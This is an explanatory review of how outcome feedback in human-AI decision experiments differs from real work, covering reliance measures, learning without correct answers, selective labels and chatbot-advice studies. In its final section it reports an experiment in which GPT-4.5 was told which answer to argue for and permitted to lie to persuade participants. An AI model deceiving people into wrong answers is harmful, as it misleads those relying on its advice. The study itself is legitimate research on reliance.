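# Trial-by-trial outcome feedback in human-AI experiments and its absence in real workflows

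## What trial-by-trial feedback is and why it matters

Trial-by-trial feedback means showing participants in an experiment the correct answer after each case, before they go on to the next. It is used in some experiments on AI-assisted decisions, where a person works through a series of cases with advice from an AI system and makes the final decision on each. Many organisations already combine AI advice with a human decision. For example, a clinician makes a diagnosis with a program's suggestion on the screen, a judge setting bail sees a risk score, and either may override the machine. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the usual reason for giving a person the final say is so that they can catch the AI's wrong recommendations.

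On average, people do not catch enough of the AI's mistakes. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, covers 1,955 measured effects. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53, where g is the difference in performance in standard deviations). In the 171 comparisons where researchers also scored the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = -0.35).

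To catch an AI's errors, a person needs some idea of where the AI tends to make them, and an obvious way to learn this is to see how earlier cases turned out. Experimenters usually have the correct answers and can show them to participants, but employers often can't do the same for workers. This difference affects how far laboratory results can be trusted to predict what will happen at work.

### One trial, step by step

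A trial is one case in an experiment. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), for example, 1,511 participants from two online panels predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. For each couple, a participant read the man's and the woman's age and race, their ratings of each other on six attributes such as attractiveness and sincerity, and a score for how similar their interests were. The participant then gave a first answer by setting a slider between 0% (a second date is very unlikely) and 100%.

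After judging twelve couples, participants saw the same twelve again with the AI's prediction beside each one, and could move the slider before giving their final answer. Other experimenters ask for the first answer, show the advice and take the final answer before moving to the next case. The AI was a statistical model with an accuracy of about 79% on couples outside its training data. Participants could earn up to $5 on top of their base pay for accurate predictions, so they had some reason to use the AI's predictions well.

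In three of the study's six conditions, the trial ended there. In the other three, the participant then saw whether the couple had gone on a second date. This is the ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which researchers score a decision. It comes too late to help with that couple, but it can help with later ones because the participant now knows how good their own guess and the AI's were. Without this feedback, the participant knows only whether their guess matched the AI's.

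Experiments usually ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people sort good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them collected an answer both before and after the advice. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), the first answer lets researchers calculate how well someone would do by optimally combining their own prediction with the AI's, and compare the real team with that benchmark. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such stage, because the recommendation is there from the start, and that people who have committed to an answer may stay anchored to it. The standard trial therefore differs from much real work even apart from any feedback it gives.

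### The schedules an experimenter can choose

An experimenter who holds the correct answers can release them in several ways.

- After every trial, as in the speed-dating conditions above. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used the same schedule with a chatbot. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with it, one at a time, and saw the correct answer after each conversation.
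- In a training phase only. Participants in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), who also predicted speed dates, learned after every question in the first part whether they and the program had been right. In the second part the answers stopped and the bonus money began.
- As aggregate feedback. The participant learns only how often the AI was right over a block of cases, say 14 of the last 20, and never finds out which six it missed.
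- With a delay, so that the outcome arrives after further decisions. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played six games with recommendations from AI advisors at each decision point, and the score came at the end of each game. A poor score could then be the fault of any move and any advisor.
- Not at all. Jones and colleagues ran their chatbot experiment a second time without the answers. Most of the published literature uses this schedule, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

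### When the truth reaches people at work

Outside the laboratory, people may learn the outcome late, only in part, or never. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples of late feedback, because people act on the advice long before they can know whether it was good. Even a known outcome may be hard to interpret. A job application can fail for many reasons, and the applicant has no clear way to tell whether the chatbot's help was one of them.

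Partial truth means that outcomes are known for only some cases. A bank that lends on the advice of a credit model learns whether its borrowers repay, but never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have. This is called selective labels, because the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way. None of the five schedules above reproduces it. To imitate a bank, an experimenter would have to show the answer only when the participant says yes, whereas ordinary trial-by-trial feedback shows it after either decision.

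Then there are matters where no answer ever comes. Jones and colleagues mention historical, interpersonal and political questions that nothing decisively resolves.

There is also a case that prompt feedback is realistic. Ahn and colleagues compare their design to using a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri. Someone who asks about the weather can tell whether the device understood, and often whether its reply was right, before asking anything else. Jones and colleagues suspect that such quick and unambiguous confirmation may be "the exception rather than the rule", and rarest where following bad advice does the most harm. These positions are compatible, since a weather query and a loan decision are very different uses of AI. Together they suggest that experiments need to be compared with specific occupations rather than with "the real world" as a whole.

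### Reliance, weight of advice and complementarity

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice. If the final answer matches the AI's on 7 cases out of 10, reliance by this simple measure is 70%. This can overstate the AI's influence. If the person had already given the AI's answer on 5 of those 7 cases before seeing it, the advice changed only 2 decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a person short of time may follow a system they distrust.

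When answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the AI's answer that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a participant first says 40%, the AI says 80%, and the participant settles on 60%, the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the participant did not move, and 1 means they adopted the AI's number. Dropping to 30% gives −0.25, a move away from the advice, and going up to 90% gives 1.25, which overshoots it. The measure becomes unreliable when the first answer is close to the AI's, because the divisor approaches zero, and Ahn and colleagues discarded cases with a gap under 15 percentage points. The formula does not include the correct answer, so a participant who moves halfway towards a wrong prediction scores the same 0.5 as one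 who moves halfway towards a right one.

Calibrated reliance means following the AI where it is likely to be right and overriding it where it is likely to be wrong. For example, a hypothetical clerk processes 10 printed and 10 handwritten forms. The AI reads 9 of the printed forms correctly but only 4 of the handwritten ones, and the clerk alone would get 7 of each. Always following the AI would give 13 correct forms out of 20, while following it only on the printed forms would give 16. Researchers would call the clerk's belief that the AI is good with print and bad with handwriting a mental model of the AI, meaning a set of beliefs about which kinds of case it gets right and wrong.

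Much of the literature uses the term "appropriate reliance" instead. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the term has no settled meaning, but that one common definition is agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. This standard is stricter than calibration because it depends on the outcome of each case. The clerk who follows the AI on all ten printed forms is well calibrated but still accepts one mistake.

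Complementarity means that a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. If the clerk alone gets 14 forms right, the AI alone gets 13 and the two together get 16, the pair achieves complementarity. A joint score of 14 would not count because it only equals the clerk's. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, formally define the condition as a team error smaller than either separate error. Some researchers call this synergy. Schoeffer and colleagues use a looser definition that only requires the team to beat the AI, which is equivalent whenever the AI alone outperforms the person alone.

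Ferrario and colleagues also stress that complementarity can be measured only afterwards and only with ground truth. So an organisation that never learns the correct answers can neither use them to teach its staff nor check whether its human-AI teams are any better than the AI by itself.

### Following more often and following in the right cases

For a yes-or-no decision, each trial can end in one of four ways.

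| | Advice followed | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Correct decision |

A reliance rate measures how often a person follows an AI's advice, regardless of whether the advice is correct. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the same rate can occur with very different levels of accuracy. In their example, an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person follows its advice on seven, so reliance is always 70%. If those seven recommendations are all correct, the person overrides only the three wrong ones and gets all ten decisions right. If one of the seven is wrong, the person has also overridden a correct one, and accuracy drops to 80%. Accuracy is 60% if two of the seven are wrong and 40% if three are.

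They also calculate expected accuracy when a person cannot tell good advice from bad and follows some fraction of it at random. It equals the share followed times the AI's accuracy, plus the share overridden times the AI's error rate. With the same 70%-accurate AI and 70% of advice followed, that is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Following 90% of the advice raises it to 66%, and following all of it gives 70%. Accuracy rises at each step even though the person gets no better at spotting mistakes. To do better than the AI on average, the person has to override it in the right places.

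Feedback could therefore improve a team's score either by persuading participants that the AI is good in general, so that they follow it more, or by showing them where it fails. In the clerk's case, aggregate feedback would show that the AI gets 13 of 20 forms right, and a clerk who knows they get 14 might sensibly ignore the AI. A clerk who sees the correct answer after each form has a chance to notice the handwriting problem and reach 16. If an experiment reports only higher accuracy, or only higher reliance, readers can't tell whether participants learned where the AI fails or came to trust it more in general.

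The table leaves out the person's first answer, which some researchers think is a mistake. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, a correct final decision is not evidence that the person weighed the advice well. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use two measures that count only initial disagreements: how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people who started with the right answer keep it despite wrong advice.

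### The claim and its opposite

The claim under test is that trial-by-trial feedback makes human-AI teams look better in the laboratory than they would be at work. Participants who see the correct answer after every trial can quickly learn to recognize when the AI is wrong. Workers who see the correct answer late, only for some cases, or never would lack that chance and keep accepting errors that the participants learned to catch.

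Berger and colleagues make the opposite claim, that most experiments give no feedback and so understate what human-AI teams can achieve. The studies they found typically had a single session, with a median of 30 trials, and participants got no practice and weren't shown the correct answers. This leaves participants little opportunity to learn where the AI is weak. The two claims are about different sets of experiments, so both could be true.

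## What a person can learn with and without the correct answers

To do better with an AI than either would alone, a person has to learn which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, such as handwritten forms, and not only how often it is wrong. The number of cases they need to see to learn this depends on whether they are shown the correct answers.

### A worked example

Suppose yes-or-no cases come in two kinds, A and B, in equal numbers. The person is right on 70% of both kinds. The AI is right on 90% of kind A and 50% of kind B, so it is also right 70% of the time overall. If the person knows only these overall rates, they have no reason to prefer the AI's answers or their own. They will score 70% if they always follow the AI, never follow it, or toss a coin to decide whose answer to use. If they follow it on A and trust themselves on B, they will score (90 + 70) ÷ 2 = 80%.

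Ziyang Guo and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to work out why a real team falls short of that 80%. They start from two reference scores. The rational baseline is the better of the scores from always using the person's answer or always using the AI's, which is 70% here. The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows the odds on each case and picks the better of the two answers, which is 80%. The ten-point difference is the most the person can gain from collaboration.

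Reliance is measured only over cases where the person and the AI disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 34 of every 100 A cases and 50 of every 100 B cases. The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI on the 34 A cases and against it on the 50 B cases, so the appropriate reliance level is 34 of 84 disagreements, or about 40%.

The framework then splits the shortfall into two parts:

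reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible score at the person's own reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best possible score at that reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

For example, someone who always follows the AI scores 70%, and nobody with that reliance level could do better, so the entire shortfall is reliance loss. A second person also scores 70%, but sides with the AI on 40% of disagreements, chosen at random. Their reliance level is exactly right, so the entire shortfall is discrimination loss, and telling them to trust the AI more or less would not help.

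Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. The original explanation for why they did not do even better was that people relied on the AI too much. The re-analysis found that excess reliance reduced their performance very little, and that most of the shortfall came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their input, so no feedback could have made the teams much better than the AI alone.

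Guo and colleagues also separate a person's belief about how likely the AI is to be right from their decision whether to follow it in a given case. A person can go wrong at either step. Trial-by-trial feedback mainly helps with the belief, and figures on the AI's past accuracy might also correct it. Someone who holds the right belief but doesn't use it may need better incentives or a prompt to stop and think.

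### Thirty cases with the answers

Now let the person see the correct answer after each of 30 cases, the length of a typical experiment, with 15 of each kind. On average the AI will be right on 13.5 of the A cases and 7.5 of the B cases, a gap of 40 percentage points. The standard error of that gap, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 15 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.15

so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors wide. Chance will rarely hide it.

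To act on what they learn, the person must also compare the AI's accuracy with their own on each kind of case. A careful person who knows they are right 70% of the time would follow the AI on one kind if it got at least 11 of the 15 cases of that kind right. After 30 answers, this rule picks the right policy for both kinds about 93% of the time, and the expected score on later cases is about 79%.

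This assumes the person already suspects that the difference between A and B matters. Real cases differ in many ways, and a person who compares the AI's record across ten irrelevant features has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a gap of two standard errors in at least one.

It also assumes that the person keeps a tally. Suppose they instead follow the AI on a kind of case if it was right the last time that kind came up. They would follow it on 90% of A cases and half of B cases and score 74%, even if they saw every correct answer. This is one reason outcome feedback has a mixed reputation in psychology. Neumann et al. (2021) cite research in which it made people's judgements less consistent, and so less accurate, on tasks where the outcome depends partly on chance. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* gives a similar explanation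 for gambles with 60:40 odds, where a poor choice often pays off and so looks like a good one.

### Thirty cases without the answers

Without the answers, the person still sees whether the AI agrees with them. Let p be the AI's accuracy on some kind of case and q the person's own. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the first happens with probability pq and the second with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so

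agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

On kind A this is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. On kind B it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%. A person who knows that q is 70% can work backwards to the AI's accuracy:

p = (agreement + q − 1) ÷ (2q − 1)

For kind A that gives (0.66 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 90%, which is correct. So a person can in principle learn where an AI fails without seeing the correct answers.

Learning from agreement is slow, however. The person's own mistakes reduce the 40-point gap in accuracy to a 16-point gap in agreement. With 15 cases of each kind, the standard error of that gap is about 18 points, so the gap is only 0.9 standard errors. A person who follows the same kind of rule as before, relying on the AI wherever agreement implies that it is more than 70% accurate, chooses correctly for both kinds only 54% of the time. Their expected score on later cases is about 75%, compared with 79%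 with the answers. It takes about 260 cases to get a gap of 2.7 standard errors from agreement alone.

In effect, the person is checking answers against their own opinion, which is wrong 30% of the time. How hard it is to learn this way depends heavily on how accurate that opinion is.

| Accuracy of the answer key | AI appears right on A | AI appears right on B | Cases needed to match 30 true answers |
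|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (true answers) | 90% | 50% | 30 |
| 90% | 82% | 50% | about 55 |
| 80% | 74% | 50% | about 110 |
| 70% (the person in the example) | 66% | 50% | about 260 |
| 60% | 58% | 50% | about 1,090 |

Someone who is right 90% of the time can learn about the AI quickly from agreement, but would gain nothing by relying on it for kind A. Someone who is right 60% of the time would gain 30 points by relying on it there, but would need over a thousand cases to learn this from agreement. Agreement is more informative when there are many possible answers, because two wrong answers then rarely match. If they never matched, agreement would be 63% on A and 35% on B.

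All of this requires the person to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. If the recommendation is on the screen from the start, agreement may just mean the person went along with it.

### Shared mistakes and misplaced confidence

The calculation above needs independent errors and a person who knows their own accuracy. Neither is safe to assume at work.

People and AI systems often find the same cases hard. A blurred scan or an ambiguous form can mislead both. If c is the covariance between the person being right and the AI being right, the formula becomes

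agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c

Suppose that errors on kind A stay independent, but on kind B the person and the AI are both wrong on 23% of cases instead of the 15% that independence implies. Then c is 0.08, a moderate correlation of about 0.35, and agreement on B rises to 66%, the same as on A. The person now infers that the AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds, follows it everywhere and scores 70%. If the AI is also wrong on every B case that the person gets wrong, agreement reaches 80%, and the AI looks more accurate on B than on A even though it is right on only half of B cases. Seeing more cases only makes the person more confident in the wrong conclusion. With the correct answers, the person avoids this problem by measuring the AI's accuracy on each kind directly.

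Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they try to judge several programs without labelled data. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) proved that each classifier's accuracy can be estimated from the patterns of agreement among them, provided that the classifiers meet standard independence assumptions. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors might be nearly independent among advisers who did not communicate, or among algorithms with different designs or separate sources of information. A person and an AI reading the same file do not fit that description well.

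*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that errors may be independent among cases that share a true answer without being independent overall. For example, suppose the person and the AI each get 90% of the true "yes" cases right but only 50% of the true "no" cases, with equal numbers of each. Both are right 70% of the time overall, and they agree on 66% of cases. The simple formula would put the AI's accuracy at 90%.

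If a set of predictions cannot all be true, at least one is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used such logical contradictions, as well as agreement, to estimate accuracy. On four real datasets, its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. A worker who sees an AI give two incompatible answers about the same customer can also infer that at least one is wrong, though only errors that produce a contradiction can be detected this way.

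The second assumption, that people know their own accuracy, is doubtful too. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), participants judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. In all three experiments they rarely looked at the equation, were less accurate than it and were highly overconfident. In the worked example, a person who believes they are right 90% of the time and sees 66% agreement on kind A would conclude that the AI is right on only 70% of those cases, and would ignore it where it could help.

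Knowing one's overall accuracy isn't enough either. Agreement of 66% on A and 50% on B would also result if the AI were right 90% of the time on both kinds and the person were right on 70% of A and 50% of B. In that situation the person should follow the AI on B, which is the opposite of what they should do in the original example, but they can't tell from the agreement rates which situation they are in.

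### Some answers, late answers and wrong answers

Many real jobs fall between full feedback and none. If a person learns the answers to a random 10% of cases, thirty cases yield only three answers, which is almost nothing, and it takes 300 cases to collect thirty. Those thirty answers also let the person estimate their own accuracy, with a standard error of about eight percentage points, and check whether their mistakes coincide with the AI's. A small random sample can therefore support the inference from agreement on the other 270 cases, or show that it is unsound. The sample has to be random because answers that arrive only when a customer complains don't represent the cases as a whole.

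Delayed answers cause few extra mistakes as long as nothing else changes. If each answer arrives 20 cases late, the person has 10 answers after 30 cases instead of 30, and the gap between A and B is about 1.5 standard errors. They reach 30 answers after 50 cases. Deciding those 20 extra cases with 70% accuracy instead of 80% adds two mistakes on average. The delay does more harm if the supplier updates the AI before the answers arrive, because the answers then apply to a system that is no longer in use. People may also struggle to remember why they made the decision.

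Recorded answers can be wrong. If the record is wrong at random 20% of the time, the AI appears to be right on 74% of kind A and 50% of kind B, and the person needs about 110 cases instead of 30. Random errors like these slow learning but don't change which kind the AI appears to be better at.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, lists several sources of labels, including expert opinion, other algorithms and stand-ins such as the cost of someone's care for their need of it. All can carry bias. If the record copies the AI's answer on half of the B cases, the AI will appear to be right on 75% of kind B and the person on 60%, when the true figures are 50% and 70%. A person who studied the record carefully would learn to follow the AI on the B cases, where their own judgment is more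 accurate. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label bias as impossible to observe from such records alone, so detecting it may take a separate experiment or an expert review.

False feedback can also harm a person's own judgement. In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, an experiment on fine visual judgements, people performed worse when they received false feedback, whether after each trial or after each block. Their performance recovered when the false feedback stopped.

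### When the decision hides the answer

With selective labels, the person's own decisions determine which answers they see. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that this problem affects hiring as well as lending, because an employer sees job performance only for the candidates it hires. *The Selective Labels Problem* stresses, for bail decisions, that the cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all cases.

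Suppose the cases in the example are loan applications. Half the applicants of each kind would repay, and the person and the AI are each as accurate on applicants who would repay as on those who would not. At first the person decides alone and notes what the AI advised. Out of 100 kind-A applicants, the person grants loans to 50, of whom 35 repay. The AI's advice was right on 45 of those 50. If the AI were equally accurate on the 50 rejected applicants, the person would lose only half the data and would learn as much from 60 cases as from 30 with every outcome known.

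But the person can't check this. The AI might have been wrong about every rejected applicant or right about every one, so the outcomes show only that its accuracy is between 45% and 95% on kind A and between 25% and 75% on kind B. These ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the person can't conclude that the AI is better on A, however many loans they make. Statisticians call this partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives results of this type for certain measures of error. It gets exact answers only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, the hidden outcomes resemble the visible ones, and that every type of case has some chance of a visible outcome.

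People who don't learn the outcome of a decision may assume it was correct. According to *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on hiring, managers often hear nothing about the candidates they reject and probably assume that the rejections were correct. If the loan officer does this, they will count all 50 rejections as correct and add the 35 good loans, for an apparent accuracy of 85%. The AI will appear to be right on only 78% of kind A, because the officer will count it as wrong whenever it would have accepted a good applicant they refused. The officer will conclude that they are better than the AI on kind A, although the AI is 20 points more accurate.

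The bias can also favour the AI. Suppose it approves 50 of the 100 kind-B applicants, and 25 of those 50 would default. The officer interviews all 50, notices warning signs that the AI has no access to, and turns down 20 of the 25 who would default but none of the others. Of the 30 loans made, 25 are repaid, so the AI's approvals look 83% correct when the true figure is 50%. The officer's refusals hide the AI's mistakes, which will appear if management decides the interviews are unnecessary and stops them.

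Following good advice also hides some later mistakes. Once the officer follows the AI on kind A, the only applicants of that kind who get loans are those the AI approves. If the AI later starts rejecting good applicants, repayments on the approved loans will look as healthy as before.

More data of the same sort does not solve this problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. These corrections typically give extra weight to the few cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases with missing outcomes. If the bank never lends to a certain type of applicant, it has no such cases to weight.

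Differences between decision-makers can help make up for missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that an applicant rejected by one officer might have been accepted by another. If a bank assigns applicants to strict and lenient officers more or less at random, it can learn something about the people the strict officers reject from the extra loans the lenient officers make. An officer who sees only their own cases cannot use this method, but their employer can. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that missing outcomes also affect anyone who evaluates a new AI system, because the available data come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

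### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful and ties outcomes to the judgements that led to them, and wicked if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example of a wicked environment is the case of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for detecting typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues before predicting that they would develop the disease, and his predictions were always right because he was spreading typhoid with his hands.

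Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, define the idea more exactly by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error. It is wicked if they differ systematically. They distinguish several ways in which this can happen, illustrated by a manager who uses a test to select job candidates:

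- Some cases are missing from the learning setting. The manager never sees how candidates with low scores would have performed. Selective labels belong here.
- The learning setting contains cases that no longer occur. For example, the strongest candidates have stopped applying and the manager hasn't noticed.
- The decision changes the outcome. The people hired get excellent mentors, so they do well whether or not the test was any good.
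- The two settings have nothing in common, as when the manager judges performance by physical appearance.

On this account, the design of an experiment with trial-by-trial feedback almost guarantees a kind environment, since the later trials usually come from the same pool as the earlier ones and the AI stays the same. The loan officer's environment is wicked. Noise alone does not make an environment wicked, although Hogarth and colleagues accept that predictions can be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. In practice, a larger sample reduces the random error that noise causes but may not reduce a systematic mismatch.

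They also argue that people tend to assume the two settings match, partly because assuming so is easy and partly because even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them. In their view, a kind environment is necessary for accurate intuition but doesn't guarantee it. Someone who goes by the most recent result can still do badly when every answer is available.

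### Recent theory and the problem it leaves open

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) is a theoretical study of how fast anyone could learn to use AI advice well. In its setup, a person makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Before each one, the person has some level of confidence that the true answer is yes, and the AI reports its own. The person must learn what to decide for each combination of the two confidence levels. They see the true answer every time, whatever they decided, so they can work out how the other decision would have turned out.

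The measure of success is regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with the best possible policy. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, for any learning method there is some problem on which expected regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). At that rate, the average loss per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. With 4 levels of human confidence and 10 of AI confidence, the person has 40 combinations to learn about, so learning can be slow even with full feedback.

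Learning is faster if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that a "yes" never becomes less likely as either rises. The person then needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and says yes if the AI's confidence is above it. Every answered case gives information about every possible cut-off, and the guaranteed limit on regret falls to the order of √(H × T × log T), which no longer depends on the number of confidence levels the AI reports.

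To test this, they replayed data from two earlier studies, one with a card game and one with tasks such as recognising sarcasm or identifying a city from a photograph. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned with less regret than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was predicting income from census data, where a "yes" did not reliably become more likely as the AI's confidence rose. Because the learners were algorithms, the results show how hard the problem is but not how people approach it.

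A person who sees every correct answer may still not learn enough if the AI controls what else they see. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, model an AI that chooses which medical tests a doctor should run. The doctor always learns the true diagnosis, but must see a test's results to learn how much weight to give them. If the AI always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures for suspected pneumonia, the doctor never learns how much weight to give oxygen readings. When test results are correlated, the doctor's guesses about the missing readings still affect the diagnosis, and a fixed set of tests can perform arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy. The best policy varies the tests at first and later settles on one set.

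In the simplest case that Guan and colleagues consider, two tests are equally important and the AI can show the doctor only one at a time. If the doctor's error about a test halves with each viewing, and each future patient counts 1% less than the one before, then under their formula, alternating the tests is better once the correlation between the tests exceeds about 0.12. The model assumes that doctors learn nothing about a test from estimates of its result, and the experiments used synthetic data.

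In both models, the learner sees the true answer every time. Corvelo Benz and colleagues say that their lower limit on regret extends easily to decisions where the answer appears only after a "yes", such as whether to give a treatment or a loan. They leave open how much alignment would speed up learning in that setting, which they call a significantly harder problem. They also assume that the AI stays the same throughout.

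## Experiments that give or withhold feedback on chatbot advice

The AI in the worked example only gives an answer, while a chatbot also argues for its answer and responds to objections. This exchange could help people notice when the chatbot is wrong, because false claims are harder to defend, or it could talk them out of justified doubts. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether people need to see the correct answers to distinguish chatbots that are always right, right half the time, or never right.

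### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it goes down). Participants got 49% of the questions right, about what they would get by guessing.

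Each participant then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The instructions called it only "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The conversations lasted a little over a minute on average, and after each one the participant answered the question again.

The assistant's track record came from the first four conversations, in which it argued for the correct answer four times, twice, or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the main measure was how many participants switched to its side.

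In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in Experiment 2 did the same tasks without seeing the answers. The fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and the assistant argued for the correct answer about half the time, regardless of its track record.

| Switched to the assistant's answer | Always right so far | Right half the time | Never right so far |
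|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (Experiment 1) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Without feedback (Experiment 2) | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, the gap between them was 34 points. The assistant that had been right half the time fell in between, but its differences from the other two were too small to rule out chance on this measure. Still, 61% of students sided with an assistant they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure of their own answers.

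These figures allow a rough estimate of how much feedback would have helped if, in the fifth conversation, the always-right assistant had been right again, the never-right one had been wrong again, and students had switched at the same rates. With feedback, 95% of students with the first assistant and 39% of those with the second would have ended up with the correct answer, an average of 67%. Without feedback, the figures would have been 90% and 11%, an average of about 51%. In the actual experiment, an assistant's record did not predict whether its fifth answer was right, so learning the record could not help students. In Experiment 1, accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

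### When a good record makes a wrong answer more convincing

Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their students might have differed in some way other than feedback. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and dropped the half-right assistant. To make students harder to sway on the final question, they used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always supported the wrong answer. Half of the groups had conversations as before, and the others saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons.

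| Switched to the wrong answer | Always right so far | Never right so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The main result held up in the conversations, where the assistant's record mattered much more with feedback than without it. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

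Feedback also did harm in this experiment. Among students whose assistant had always been right, it raised acceptance of a wrong answer from 38% to 67%. Jones and colleagues did not test this increase separately, but with about 50 students in each group it is roughly three standard errors. Among students whose assistant had always been wrong, feedback reduced acceptance by a similar amount, from 48% to 21%. Averaged across the two groups, acceptance was 44% with feedback and 43% without, so feedback changed which students were misled but hardly changed how many.

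The students who switched may have been reasoning well. Those with feedback had seen the assistant get four out of four right. They had also learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, a result the experimenters had arranged through their choice of questions. If someone starts with no idea how accurate a source is, a standard formula estimates the chance that its next answer is right as (number right + 1) ÷ (number seen + 2). That gives 5/6, or 83%, for the assistant and 3/6, or 50%, for the student, so on those numbers switching was the sensible choice.

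The students learned how accurate the assistant was on average. They could not learn to tell which of its answers were wrong, because neither assistant tended to get a particular type of question wrong. The experiment therefore shows that feedback changes how much people rely on an assistant, but it does not show whether feedback helps them choose between its good and bad answers. In an ordinary workplace, staff who see feedback confirming that a tool is right 95% of the time may become more likely to accept the 5% of its answers that are wrong.

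Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the first two experiments, where about 90% of students switched without any feedback, leaving little room for an increase. It fits Experiment 3 less well, because students there had strong reasons to resist, and a confirmed good record raised acceptance about as much as a confirmed bad one lowered it.

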